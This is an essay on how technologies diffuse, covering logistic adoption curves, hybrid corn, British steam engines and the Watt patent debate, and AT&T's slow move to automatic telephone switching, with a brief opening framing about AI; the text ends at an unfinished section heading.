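# How steam engines, airplanes, telephones, antibiotics and mRNA vaccines spread, and what they suggest about AI

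## How new technologies spread, and how the spread is measured

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among the people, firms or countries that could use it. Economists, sociologists and historians have studied it for most of a century, in cases including seed corn, prescription drugs and telephones. The economists Comin and Mestieri (2014) distinguish it from adoption, which is one farmer's or firm's decision to take up a technology. Diffusion is the combined result of those decisions over time.

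Many people expect AI to develop as earlier technologies did, over decades and through many firms and inventors who copy, sell to, sue and learn from one another. They expect large benefits to arrive long after the first working version. Kishtainy (2025) supports this view of the timing in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *F&D*. He groups AI with steam power, electricity and computing, whose full effects required a broad reorganization of the economy. But he adds that AI's effects may come sooner than those of its predecessors, because computing raised productivity much faster than early steam engines did. Discussing how much sooner requires a way to measure speed, which takes a few definitions and one equation.

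### Invention, first commercial use and diffusion

Economists since Joseph Schumpeter in the 1930s have divided the life of a technology into three stages: invention (the first demonstration that it can work), innovation (its first commercial use) and diffusion (its spread). Many years can pass between one stage and the next. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago demonstrated controlled nuclear fission in 1942, and the nuclear power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, opened about sixteen years later.

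Much of the statistical work on diffusion rests on the case of hybrid corn. Breeders make it by crossing inbred parent lines, which are weak but can produce vigorous offspring. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, the economist Griliches (1960) traced the idea of such crosses to Darwin and earlier, the modern breeding method to 1918 at the latest, and the first substantial commercial use to the early 1930s. By 1959 hybrids covered close to 100% of the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt. Hybrid corn therefore took about 25 years, about 40 years or far longer to spread, depending on whether the count begins with commercial use, the breeding method or the original idea. The same problem arises with AI.

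Invention continues after a technology goes on sale, although the three-stage scheme can be read to mean that it stops then. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, points out that new technologies first appear in a rudimentary form. The many small improvements that make them worth having come as they spread, because makers and users learn from each version. Hall (2003) likewise counts learning, imitation and feedback during diffusion as part of innovation.

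Hybrid corn is an example. A hybrid that suited Iowa's growing season was often useless in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area. Superior hybrids reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s but the South only in the mid-1940s. In 1938 a Georgia farmer had no good hybrid to plant, though an Iowan might have thought him backward for not planting one.

### The logistic curve

On a graph of adoption against time, most technologies trace an S: a slow start, a fast middle, a levelling off. The usual formula for this S-curve is the logistic function:

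p(t) = K / (1 + e^(-b(t-m)))

The date in years is t, and p(t) is the adoption share, the fraction of possible users who use the technology at all at that date. K is the ceiling, the share at which the spread stops. The midpoint m is the date when the share reaches half of K and the curve is steepest. The growth rate b sets how quickly the technology spreads, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. While the share is tiny, it grows by nearly the same percentage every year, about 22% at b = 0.2 and about 65% at b = 0.5.

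A common measure of speed is the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. p(t) reaches 0.1K when the exponential term equals 9, at t = m - ln(9)/b, and 0.9K when the term equals 1/9, at t = m + ln(9)/b. The time between them is 2 ln(9)/b, or about 4.4/b, which is about 22 years if b = 0.2 and about 9 years if b = 0.5.

Two details cause confusion when people compare such durations. First, the percentages are shares of the ceiling, not of the whole population, so a technology with a ceiling of 40% reaches the 90% mark when 36% of possible users have it. Second, studies use different windows. Griliches used 12% to 88%, which takes four years at a growth rate of 1.0, whereas 10% to 90% takes 4.4 years.

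A worse problem is that early data barely constrain the ceiling, K. If two technologies have each reached 1% of possible users and have the same growth rate, b = 0.5, but ceilings of 100% and 20%, their shares two years later are 2.7% and 2.5%, a difference that survey error would hide. Ten years after the start, the shares are 60% and 18%. Anyone who fits a logistic curve to the first few years of a new technology is therefore mostly guessing at K, even if the curve fits the data well.

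Some economists have also criticized the formula. Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki, in *The Diffusion of Innovations*, argued that assuming a logistic shape can badly bias the estimates and make it hard to compare technologies. They proposed measuring speed without that assumption, by the average time between the adoption dates of two randomly chosen adopters. Looking back on his early work, Griliches said he "was not entirely happy" with a curve in which time alone drives adoption. The logistic curve summarizes a finished spread well, but forecasting with it assumes that b and K stay constant, and improvements to a technology as it spreads can change both.

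### Why the curve has an S-shape

One standard explanation, usually associated with the sociologist Everett Rogers and the marketing scholar Frank Bass, is word of mouth. It assumes that, among people who will eventually adopt, a non-user's chance of adopting each year is proportional to the fraction who already have. The yearly increase in the share of users is then b × p × (1 - p/K), where p is the current share, K is the final share, and b sets the pace of adoption. The increase is small at first because there are few users to spread the word, and it becomes small again as the remaining non-users run out. The resulting curve is exactly the logistic.

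The survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* calls this the epidemic model and says it assumes that a lack of information about the technology and how to use it limits the speed of adoption. The rule produces no adopters at p = 0, so the first adopters must start for another reason. "Word of mouth" also covers several different processes. The blog post *Diffusion By Learning* quotes a division into contagion, where contact with a user is enough; social influence, where people conform once enough others have adopted; and social learning, where people wait for evidence that the technology works.

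The other standard explanation is that adopters differ. Suppose a new machine pays for itself only on farms above a certain size, and that this size falls each year as the machine gets cheaper. If most farms are medium-sized, with a few very large and a few very small, the few very large ones buy early, most buy within a short span and the smallest buy last. Adoption then follows an S-curve even if every farmer knew all about the machine from the first day. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, credits an unpublished 1969 paper by the economic historian Paul David with deriving S-shaped diffusion from differences among adopters in this way.

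Economists often cite the hybrid corn study for this second explanation, though its argument was a little different. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to each state and crop-reporting district, which reduced the differences among areas to differences in starting date, slope and ceiling. He took the S-shape as already known and tried to explain why these three numbers varied so much from place to place. He attributed the variation in each largely to profit.

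Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. Seed companies had gone first to the places with the biggest market for seed. Griliches found a rank correlation of 0.7 between the density of an area's market and its date of entry, and 0.9 if he left out the Southeast, where public experiment stations had produced little of use until the mid-1940s. Farmers also switched faster where hybrids were more profitable. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, which meant many extra bushels on rich land and few on poor land. Adoption levelled off at 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, because yields there were so low and erratic that many farmers stood to lose money on the seed.

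Sociologists had studied the same farmers and explained who adopted first by personality, education and social standing. Griliches tried measures of living standards in his comparison of states, but they did not help explain the differences. He conceded that poor people and poor corn land were so often found in the same parts of the United States that it was hard to tell which slowed adoption. His best evidence that the land was the cause came from the western edge of the Corn Belt, where adoption was slow even though the people were not especially poor. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a single region.

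His account also included information. Farmers doubted that the new seed was any good, and a more profitable seed convinces people sooner because a large difference in yield shows up in fewer seasons than a small one. Both explanations can be true of the same technology, and the survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* adds others, including herd behaviour once one variant of a technology pulls ahead. An S-curve alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The explanation matters for predicting or changing the speed of adoption, because publicity helps if people lack information but does nothing for a farmer who has worked out that the seed will lose him money.

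### Adoption share and intensity of use

Almost no Iowa farmer put all his corn land into hybrids the first time he tried them, so the share of farmers who had planted some hybrid seed was higher than the share of corn acres planted with it. The share of farmers is an adoption share, while the share of acres also reflects intensity of use, which is how much adopters use a technology, for example in hours, horsepower or doses.

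Adoption share and intensity of use can rank technologies in opposite orders. In a district of 100 farms, for example, 80 might own a weather radio and listen for one hour a week, while 20 own a milking machine and run it for 30 hours a week. The radio is four times as widespread, but each milking machine is used thirty times as much as each radio. Across the district, the milking machines are used for 600 hours a week and the radios for 80. An accurate headline about either technology could still give a poor idea of how far it had changed farming.

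Researchers often have to use whatever measure exists, because adoption shares require data on individual firms or households, which are scarce for most countries and most of history. Comin and Mestieri (2010), in *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, instead used national totals, such as the number of telephones in a country or the tons of steel from a given type of furnace, to estimate both intensity and adoption lags (the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country). National totals are available for many more places and years, but they mix the number of users with the amount of use. They therefore do not follow a logistic curve, because a country can go on adding telephones long after every household has one. The formula ln(81)/b applies to shares and should not be used for totals.

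### General-purpose technologies and collective invention

Unlike hybrid corn, which changed one crop, a general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The term comes from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples.

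Such technologies tend to need a lot of complementary investment, the spending on skills, redesign and infrastructure that has to come before a technology becomes profitable. Hybrid seed needed very little of it from the farmer, who could try a few acres and keep the rest of his land as it was. A railway company can't try out a new technology on a tenth of its network as cheaply. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied diesel locomotives, continuous mining machines and other industrial equipment, and found that the size of the initial investment and the relative profit together accounted for most of the variation in how fast firms adopted different innovations. Griliches cites this study in support of his own results. Complementary investment also delays the benefits of adoption, so a firm that counts as an adopter on the day it buys a machine may wait years to gain from it.

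In work from 1983 that Nuvolari summarizes, the economic historian Robert Allen distinguished four sources of invention in capitalist economies: non-profit institutions such as universities, company research laboratories, individual inventors, and what he called collective invention, in which rival firms openly share their designs and results. His example of collective invention was the iron industry of Cleveland, in the north of England, between 1850 and 1875. Ironmasters there spent little on research, but they told their competitors how their blast furnaces were built and how well they ran. Furnace heights and blast temperatures rose steadily in small steps, and fuel consumption and costs fell.

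## Steam engines, 1712–1907

Steam power spread slowly. Thomas Newcomen had a working engine by 1712, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until about 1830, and it contributed most to productivity after 1850. The engine improved a great deal in the meantime. James Watt patented the most famous improvement, while engineers in the Cornish mines made many small ones and shared them openly, the same kind of collective invention that Allen found among the Cleveland ironmasters.

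### Newcomen's engine and Watt's condenser

Flooding limited how deep miners could dig, and Newcomen built his engine to pump the water out. A piston in an upright, open-topped cylinder hung from one end of a large rocking beam, and the pump rods hung from the other. Steam from a boiler filled the cylinder below the piston. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, which lifted the pump rods. Because the air pushed the piston, the steam needed no more than atmospheric pressure, so metalworkers of the time could easily make parts that contained it.

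The engine was simple and reliable, but the cold water chilled the cylinder along with the steam, so at every stroke fresh steam had to reheat the metal before it could do anything useful. Coal mines could afford the wasted fuel because their coal was cheap. Cornwall's copper and tin mines brought their coal by sea from Wales, and the cost of that coal kept the engine from spreading widely there.

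Watt's solution, which he patented in 1769, was to condense the steam in a second vessel, the separate condenser, connected to the cylinder through a valve. He kept the condenser cold while the cylinder stayed hot. He also closed the top of the cylinder and used steam instead of air to push the piston down.

Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water that an engine raised one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Duty measured fuel efficiency, and fuel was the largest running cost. Nuvolari traces duty through the eighteenth century. In 1772 the engineer John Smeaton, who had varied the parts of a small model one at a time, built a Newcomen engine with a duty of 9.45 million, almost double that of earlier engines. Watt's first pumping engines reached 18 million, and his mature design reached 26 million. According to an 1844 treatise by the engineer William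 Pole, the average Cornish engine by then exceeded 50 million and the best exceeded 100 million.

A pound of good coal releases about 10 million foot-pounds of heat. Smeaton's engine turned about 1% of that heat into useful work, Watt's about 3% and the best Cornish engines about 12%. Watt almost tripled the work that Smeaton's engine got from a pound of coal, and his little-known successors in Cornwall roughly quadrupled what Watt's engine got.

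### Boulton and Watt in Cornwall

Expensive coal made Cornwall the first important market for Watt's engine. Between 1777 and 1801 Watt and his business partner, the industrialist Matthew Boulton, put up 49 pumping engines there. They provided drawings, supervised the construction and supplied a few critical parts at cost, and the mine bought the rest elsewhere. Their profit came from a royalty of one third of what the mine saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work.

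Suppose a mine would have spent £900 a year on coal for a Newcomen engine with a duty of 9 million. A Watt engine with a duty of 18 million would need £450 of coal. The mine would pay Boulton and Watt £150 of the £450 it saved and keep £300.

Mine owners liked these terms at first but later resented them. The royalty was highest in winter, when the engines had the most water to pump and the mines produced the least ore. The owners also learned how much they owed only after the payment was due. Several Cornish engineers also had ideas for better engines but could not get a licence to use the separate condenser. The best known was Jonathan Hornblower, who in 1781 patented a compound engine, in which steam worked in two cylinders in turn.

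Some mines installed "pirate" engines by local builders, which led to years of lawsuits that Boulton and Watt won in 1799. The patent, which Parliament had extended in 1775, expired in 1800, and Cornish mines never ordered another engine from them.

### Lean's Engine Reporter

After the patent ended, mine owners were content to have stopped paying royalties and let their engines deteriorate for about a decade. In 1811 a group of mine captains, as Cornish mine managers were called, began to publish a monthly report on the county's pumping engines. It gave the design of each engine, how its operators ran it and what duty it achieved. The captains wanted the best methods to spread and the engineers to compete. Joel Lean, a respected mine captain, was the first compiler of the report, which became known as Lean's Engine Reporter and continued until 1904.

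In 1812 Richard Trevithick built the first pumping engine of the type later called Cornish. It used steam well above atmospheric pressure. A valve cut off the supply early in the stroke, and the trapped steam expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way, so each charge of steam did more work before it went to the condenser. Trevithick did not patent the engine, so anyone could copy it. Over the next three decades other engineers raised the pressure, cut off the steam earlier, enlarged the boilers and reduced heat loss. Pole found these changes so gradual that he could hardly tell when they happened or who made them.

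Most of these engineers did not patent their work either. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, counted British steam engine patents by the inventor's address. Cornwall had 9.38% of them from 1698 to 1812, more than any area except London and Middlesex, but only 0.89% from 1813 to 1852, when its engines were the most efficient in the country. Its share fell because patenting grew much faster elsewhere. Cornish inventors took out 12 patents in the first 115 years and 9 in the next 40, so their yearly rate more than doubled but stayed low, while the rest of Britain went from about one steam patent a year to about 25.

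The careers of individual engineers are better evidence. Arthur Woolf returned to Cornwall in 1812 with a patented compound engine and offered it for a share of the fuel savings, as Boulton and Watt had done. Most mine owners waited until the patent expired in 1818 before adopting it. When Woolf invented an improved valve in 1823, he did not patent it. In 1841 James Sims patented another compound engine. One of these engines had the second-best duty in the Reporter, but mine owners and other engineers still preferred not to adopt the design.

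Publishing results suited the owners because of how they financed their mines. Investors, known as adventurers, usually divided a mine into 64 shares, and many held shares in several mines. These investors gained when the best engineer at one of their mines taught something to the engineers at the others. Better engines also made ore deposits across the district more valuable.

The engineers gained in a different way, because mines hired them for one engine at a time and a high duty in the Reporter was their best advertisement.

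Sharing was especially useful because nobody had a theory that could predict how an engine would perform. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, but the best Cornish engines had already reached 47 million by about 1821, according to Pole's figures. Engineers had to extrapolate from existing engines, and the Reporter gave every engineer the results of dozens of them.

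*Diffusing New Technology without Dissipating Rents* (Bessen and Nuvolari, 2017) shows how a firm can help its competitors and keep its profits while an old technology and a new one exist side by side. Suppose mines with old engines produce copper at £10 a ton and mines with new engines at £7, but the new engines can't yet supply the whole market. Buyers still need copper from the old mines, so the price stays at about £10 and a mine with a new engine earns £3 a ton. If its engineer then finds a way to reduce the cost to £6, it earns £4 whether or not it tells its neighbours. Economists usually expect a firm that helps its competitors to lose its profits because competition lowers the price, but here that happens only once the new engines can supply everyone. Secrecy might then become worth more than the benefits of sharing.

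The duty of Cornish engines rose quickly from 1811 until about 1846, and Nuvolari attributes the acceleration to the sharing of information. Sharing probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because Trevithick's high-pressure engine arrived within about a year of the first report, some of the early gains must have come from repairing neglected engines, and expanding copper mining gave engineers many new engines to experiment on.

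### Whether Watt's patent delayed progress

The economists Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *James Watt*, use this history to argue against patents in general. They say Watt got ahead of his rivals with a clever idea and then used the courts to stay ahead. They estimate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under the patent and more than 4,000 a year in the three decades afterwards. Fuel efficiency, they say, changed little until the patent expired and then rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. In their view, inventors such as Trevithick and Woolf held back their improvements until they could no longer be sued, which delayed both the high-pressure engine and economic development by about sixteen years.

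The horsepower comparison is weaker than it looks, because total horsepower grew by about 5% a year both before and after 1800. Boldrin and Levine put it at about 5,000 in 1760 and about 35,000 in 1800, and the usual estimate for 1830 is 160,000. Steady 5% growth adds more horsepower each year than the year before, with or without a change in the law. The fuel efficiency figures have a problem too, since the duty (fuel efficiency) of Watt's own engines rose from 18 to 26 million while the patent was in force, and Cornish engines stagnated for a decade after it expired.

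George Selgin and John Turner have answered Boldrin and Levine three times. In *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006), they replied to an earlier version of the argument, which they said rested on a distorted summary of the record. In *Watt, Again?*, they found many of the same faults in the 2008 version. Their fullest reply is *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011). There they accept that high-pressure steam developed only after 1800, but blame other causes, including a widespread belief that high-pressure engines were too dangerous. They also suggest that the patent may have hastened the technology by giving inventors a reason to avoid Watt's condenser. Trevithick avoided it in the small high-pressure engines he developed from the late 1790s, which released their used steam into the air.

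Much depends on what Watt's patent covered. Nuvolari reads it as applying to any engine that used steam as its working substance, so that even an engine without a condenser could have infringed it. Selgin and Turner argue that the law of the time did not allow a patent on a general idea, and that Watt's patent therefore protected only the condenser. In *Intellectual Steam* (2010), Langlois, an economist sceptical of broad patents, found their case persuasive.

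The two sides also disagree about how Boulton and Watt behaved. Boldrin and Levine quote the economist Frederic Scherer, generally a supporter of patents, who concluded that the firm's refusal to license other engine makers clearly held back improvements. In *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, Bottomley (2021) used new archival material to argue that the partners were reluctant to sue and were ultimately willing to license. He considers the condenser an almost ideal example of how patents should work. This view has some merit, since Boulton financed the engine on the strength of the patent. However, according to Boldrin and Levine, the partners had broken even by 1783, seventeen years before the patent expired.

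Watt's patent probably did hold back the compound engine, because Hornblower's design needed a condenser and the courts stopped him from using one. The case that it held back high-pressure steam is much weaker, and the claim that it delayed the industrial revolution is weaker still, because steam was too small a part of the economy. Langlois cites a calculation by the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if Watt had not invented his engine.

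### How many engines Britain built, and where

Historians have had to count eighteenth-century steam engines using company archives, newspapers, insurance records and local histories. In 1967, John Harris suggested that 1,330 might be a conservative total. John Kanefsky and John Robey published a list of over 2,000 in 1980. Kanefsky's *Steam Engine Building in the Eighteenth Century* reports that the current version has more than 2,500, plus over 200 possible engines. The count has nearly doubled since 1967.

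For 38% of the engines, the list gives only the date of the first surviving mention, which for an early colliery engine could be many years after construction. Its largest gap is in the small engines that foundries built for textile mills and other factories from the late 1780s. These omissions make steam's spread in the last years of the century look slower than it was.

In S-curves fitted to each county's data from an earlier version of the list, Newcomen engines took an average of 68 years to go from 10% to 90% of their ceiling, and Watt engines took 18. Newcomen engines took less than 40 years in Cornwall, Lancashire and several Scottish counties, but more than 100 in Warwickshire and Shropshire. Part of the difference between Newcomen and Watt engines is real, because Watt's engine used less fuel and Boulton and Watt sold it across the whole country, while local craftsmen built most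 Newcomen engines for nearby customers.

The 18-year figure is still somewhat doubtful. The first successful Watt engine dates from 1775 and the list stops at 1800, so the estimate of where the spread would end rests on only 25 years of data. The curves also track the cumulative number of engines built, without subtracting those that owners scrapped. The ceilings are therefore numbers of engines and don't measure the share of mines or factories that used steam.

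Coal prices explain much of where steam engines were adopted. Between 1775 and 1800, a county with expensive coal acquired about six fewer Newcomen engines and between three and four fewer Watt engines than an otherwise similar county with cheap coal. Cheap coal mattered more to owners of Newcomen engines because those engines used fuel less efficiently. Watt engines reached parts of south-east England where Newcomen engines were almost absent. Cornwall adopted both types quickly despite its expensive coal, because deep mines had to close if they could not drain their water.

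Water wheels used no fuel, and where there was a good stream they remained cheaper than steam for many purposes well into the nineteenth century. But counties with more water wheels also had more Newcomen engines. A Newcomen engine moved too unevenly to drive most machinery well, so factory owners often used it to pump water back above a water wheel, which drove the machines. Ironworks did something similar when drought lowered the streams. In these cases, steam engines helped water wheels do more work before replacing them.

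### Why steam contributed most after 1850

The economic historian Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, uses Kanefsky's estimates of the power available in Britain:

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 |

Water power kept growing for a century after Watt's patent. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles together used almost half of all steam power, and agriculture used very little. These figures measure capacity, not the share of firms that had adopted steam or how much steam added to the economy.

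Crafts estimated steam's contribution to economic growth using growth accounting, a method that divides growth among its sources. He added two parts. The first is the gain from giving each worker more steam power, calculated as the growth rate of horsepower per worker multiplied by the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines. The second is the gain from cheaper power, calculated as the saving from the fall in the cost of a horsepower, as a share of national income, spread over the period.

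Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker from stationary steam engines grew by 3.9% a year, and the engines' share of income was 2.2%. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of about 0.09 percentage points a year. The annual cost of one horsepower also fell, from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Across 9.659 million horsepower, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national income. Spread over forty years, the saving adds about 0.05 points a year, which brings the total contribution to 0.14 points a year.

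The same method, with a separate calculation for railways, gives these contributions to the yearly growth of output per worker, in percentage points:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The early contributions were small even though steam was growing quickly. Horsepower per worker rose by 4.3% a year from 1760 to 1800, faster than it did after 1870. But the engines' share of national income was then only about 0.1%, so their growth added almost nothing to the total. Steam's contribution peaked about 80 years after Watt's patent and about 140 years after Newcomen's engine. Crafts notes that electricity had its main effect on American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations.

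Steam had to become much cheaper before most factories wanted it. The yearly cost of one horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill was £20.4 in 1800 and still £20.4 in 1830. It fell to £13.4 by 1850, £8.0 by 1870 and £4.0 by 1910. The main reason was high-pressure steam, which needed stronger boilers than the early engineers could make. In textile mills it began to pay only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Progress in the theory of heat around 1850 then explained why high pressure saved fuel, and engineers put much more effort into it. Coal consumption fell from about 30 pounds per horsepower with Newcomen engines to 12.5 with Watt's, 5 in the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. (Crafts gives these as amounts per year, but they make sense only per hour.)

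Cornish mines had used high-pressure steam for three decades by then, and had published the results every month in Lean's Reporter. *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009) describes how Cornish engineers took the lead in this type of engine. Its fuel savings were widely discussed at once, but manufacturers elsewhere mostly kept Watt's low-pressure design until the late 1840s. Some did not believe the Cornish figures. The engineer Robert Armstrong called them "gross exaggerations" in 1839 and saw nothing in Cornish practice that Lancashire could profitably imitate. Others were afraid of the pressure. Coal was also cheap in Lancashire, so even a mill owner who believed the figures had less to gain from a Cornish engine than a Cornish mine did, much like the farmers in western Nebraska for whom hybrid corn offered little profit.

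Railways supplied about two thirds of steam's contribution between 1850 and 1870, so high-pressure steam in factories explains only part of the peak. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By 1855 railway capital equaled 30% of annual national income, and rail traffic more than tripled between the early 1850s and the mid-1870s. The railways' contribution then fell as construction slowed. Stationary engines contributed slightly more after 1870 than before, and kept spreading until electric motors began to replace them in factories.

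Several of these numbers are uncertain because records of steam power from 1800 to 1838 are poor, and Crafts assumed that its cost did not fall between 1800 and 1830. He reports that other plausible assumptions would not change his main conclusions. The method also leaves out spillovers, such as better factory layouts that steam made possible. He argues that these were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had first developed the major textile machines for other kinds of power. They may have been substantial afterwards, when improved engines gave smoother power and made larger factories practical, and steamships made international trade cheaper. Including them would raise the late peak.

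Crafts's figures imply that even at its peak, between 1831 and 1873, steam accounted for only about a quarter of the growth in British output per worker, which rose by a little over 1% a year. Information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain.

### Boiler explosions and the first safety laws

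High-pressure steam saved fuel, but a bursting boiler could kill everyone near it. The fear that Selgin and Turner describe was reasonable, because boilermakers then worked with poor metal and had no reliable way to calculate its strength.

In Britain some users of steam tried to manage the danger of boiler explosions themselves. After an explosion at Stockport in 1851, the Lancashire engineer William Fairbairn called for an association to keep registers of boilers, modelled on the reports on Cornish engines. The Manchester Steam Users' Association began work in 1855. It reported to its members on the safety and efficiency of their boilers, identifying each firm by a number unless it agreed to be named. Nuvolari notes that the association attracted only a small portion of steam users. Unlike Cornish engineers, who had wanted the public to see their results, mill owners had little to gain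 from publicity about a dangerous boiler.

In the United States, steamboat explosions led to federal safety laws. Robert Fulton had started a regular passenger service on the Hudson River in 1807, and the boats that later worked the western rivers commonly used high-pressure engines. Congress passed the first safety law in 1838. It required owners to have hulls and boilers inspected, but it did not define a safe boiler or create an effective body of inspectors, and serious explosions continued. A much stricter law followed in 1852, 45 years after Fulton's service began. It required inspectors to test the boilers of passenger steamers with water under pressure, limited the boilers' working pressure, and introduced licences for engineers and pilots.

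## Telephones and factory electric motors, 1876–1978

Electric motors began to replace steam engines in American factories in the 1880s, when telephone exchanges were also opening in many large American cities. Both technologies worked well long before they had their full effect. Factories took about forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because most of the gain came from new buildings and layouts. Automatic telephone switching equipment was available to AT&T from about 1890, but the company did not close its last manual exchange until 1978.

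### Bell's patents and the spread of the telephone

Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated the telephone in 1876, and the Bell Telephone Company began business the next year. The first exchange opened in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1878. Every subscriber's wire ran to the exchange, where an operator could connect it to any other, so a town did not need a separate wire between each pair of telephones. Bell's patents gave the company a monopoly. It licensed exchanges in other cities, bought a manufacturer, Western Electric, and set up the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) to connect the cities. In 1899 AT&T became the parent of the group, known as the Bell System.

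The main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and the business grew at once, whereas Cornish engines had stagnated for a decade after Watt's patent ended. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how thousands of independent companies entered. Some built competing networks in cities, and many served rural areas that Bell had ignored. AT&T bought up independents and refused to connect its lines to the rest, so its subscribers could not call theirs. The Department of Justice took notice, and a 1913 settlement effectively made AT&T a regulated monopoly. By 1932 it served nearly 80% of American telephones.

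Between 1902 and 1937 the number of telephones in the country grew about tenfold and the number of calls about sixfold, so the average telephone carried about 40% fewer calls in 1937 than in 1902. This was probably because the people with the most calls to make had subscribed first.

In 1930, more than fifty years after the first telephone exchange opened, most American households still had no telephone. According to the Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States*, about 35% had one in 1920 and about 41% in 1930. The share then fell to about 31% in 1933, because customers rented their telephones and could save money in the Depression by giving them up. *America Calling*, a history of the telephone by the sociologist Claude Fischer, describes how farmers had already begun to do so in the 1920s. The national share passed its 1930 level only in the early 1940s, but it reached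 about 62% in 1950 and 90% in 1970.

An S-curve never falls, so it cannot describe a drop like this one. A logistic curve fitted to the household shares in 1930 would also have given a bad forecast. Growth was slowing, so the fitted ceiling would probably have been somewhere in the forties, in percent.

### Why automatic switching took until 1978

In a manual exchange, a lamp lit when a subscriber wanted to make a call. An operator asked for the number and plugged a cord into the switchboard to complete the circuit. In a city with several exchanges, she usually passed the call to a second operator, who rang the person being called. At busy times the first operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000.

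Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. He is said to have suspected the local operator, a competitor's wife, of diverting his calls. In later versions of his system, the caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange, one after another, until they connected the call. Strowger offered the invention to the Bell System, which did not reply, according to an economic history article from the Richmond Fed. Bell's managers thought that human operators were more flexible and gave better service, and they disliked making customers do the work of dialing.

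Several independent companies bought Strowger's equipment, especially for small rural exchanges where they could not afford an operator day and night. AT&T's engineers studied these installations closely, and the company acquired some of them when it bought the independents that owned them. AT&T's own trials in the early 1900s failed to save money or improve service, and about another decade passed before automatic equipment matched operators in speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T advised its regional companies to install automatic switching in large cities. Its first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service covered 32% of the Bell System by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, stayed in service until June 1978.

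Feigenbaum and Gross chose to study AT&T because the usual reasons for slow adoption don't apply to it. It was the largest American employer, could borrow easily, made its own equipment and knew all about the new technology. They attribute the thirty-year delay before 1919 partly to the state of the equipment and partly to how many other things depended on the operators. Operators timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing, helped callers who had the wrong number, and dealt with emergencies. Callers also gave operators city numbers as the name of an exchange and four digits. They couldn't dial a name on ten numbered holes, so AT&T printed letters beside the numbers to let them dial the first three letters of the exchange. It also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire exchanges or put up new buildings, teach the public to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices.

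This account of complementary investment is convincing for the early decades, but by the 1920s AT&T had a standard procedure for converting a city. Feigenbaum and Gross use the size of exchanges to explain the next sixty years. An exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q-1)/2 possible connections, or about 2 million for 2,000 subscribers, 200 million for 20,000 and 1 billion for 45,000. They assume that the cost of manual service grows with the number of possible connections. If so, automation saves about a hundred times as much in an exchange with ten times as many subscribers.

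That assumption probably exaggerates the advantage of size, since operators were paid to connect the calls people made and most possible connections were never used. But big exchanges did need more operators to handle each call, and AT&T converted the largest cities first. Feigenbaum and Gross used old newspapers to find when each city changed over. By 1940, AT&T or another company had at least partly converted 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Santa Catalina Island had about 2,000 residents.

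Monopoly is another possible cause, because a company without competitors has less reason to hurry. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that it mattered much. Regulators let AT&T raise prices to pay for new equipment, and conversion took about as long abroad, from 1912 to 1976 in the United Kingdom and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But both countries' telephone services were also monopolies, run by the state, so the comparison does not show how quickly competing companies would have converted. Feigenbaum and Gross accept that the effect of competition is hard to settle.

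### What happened to the operators

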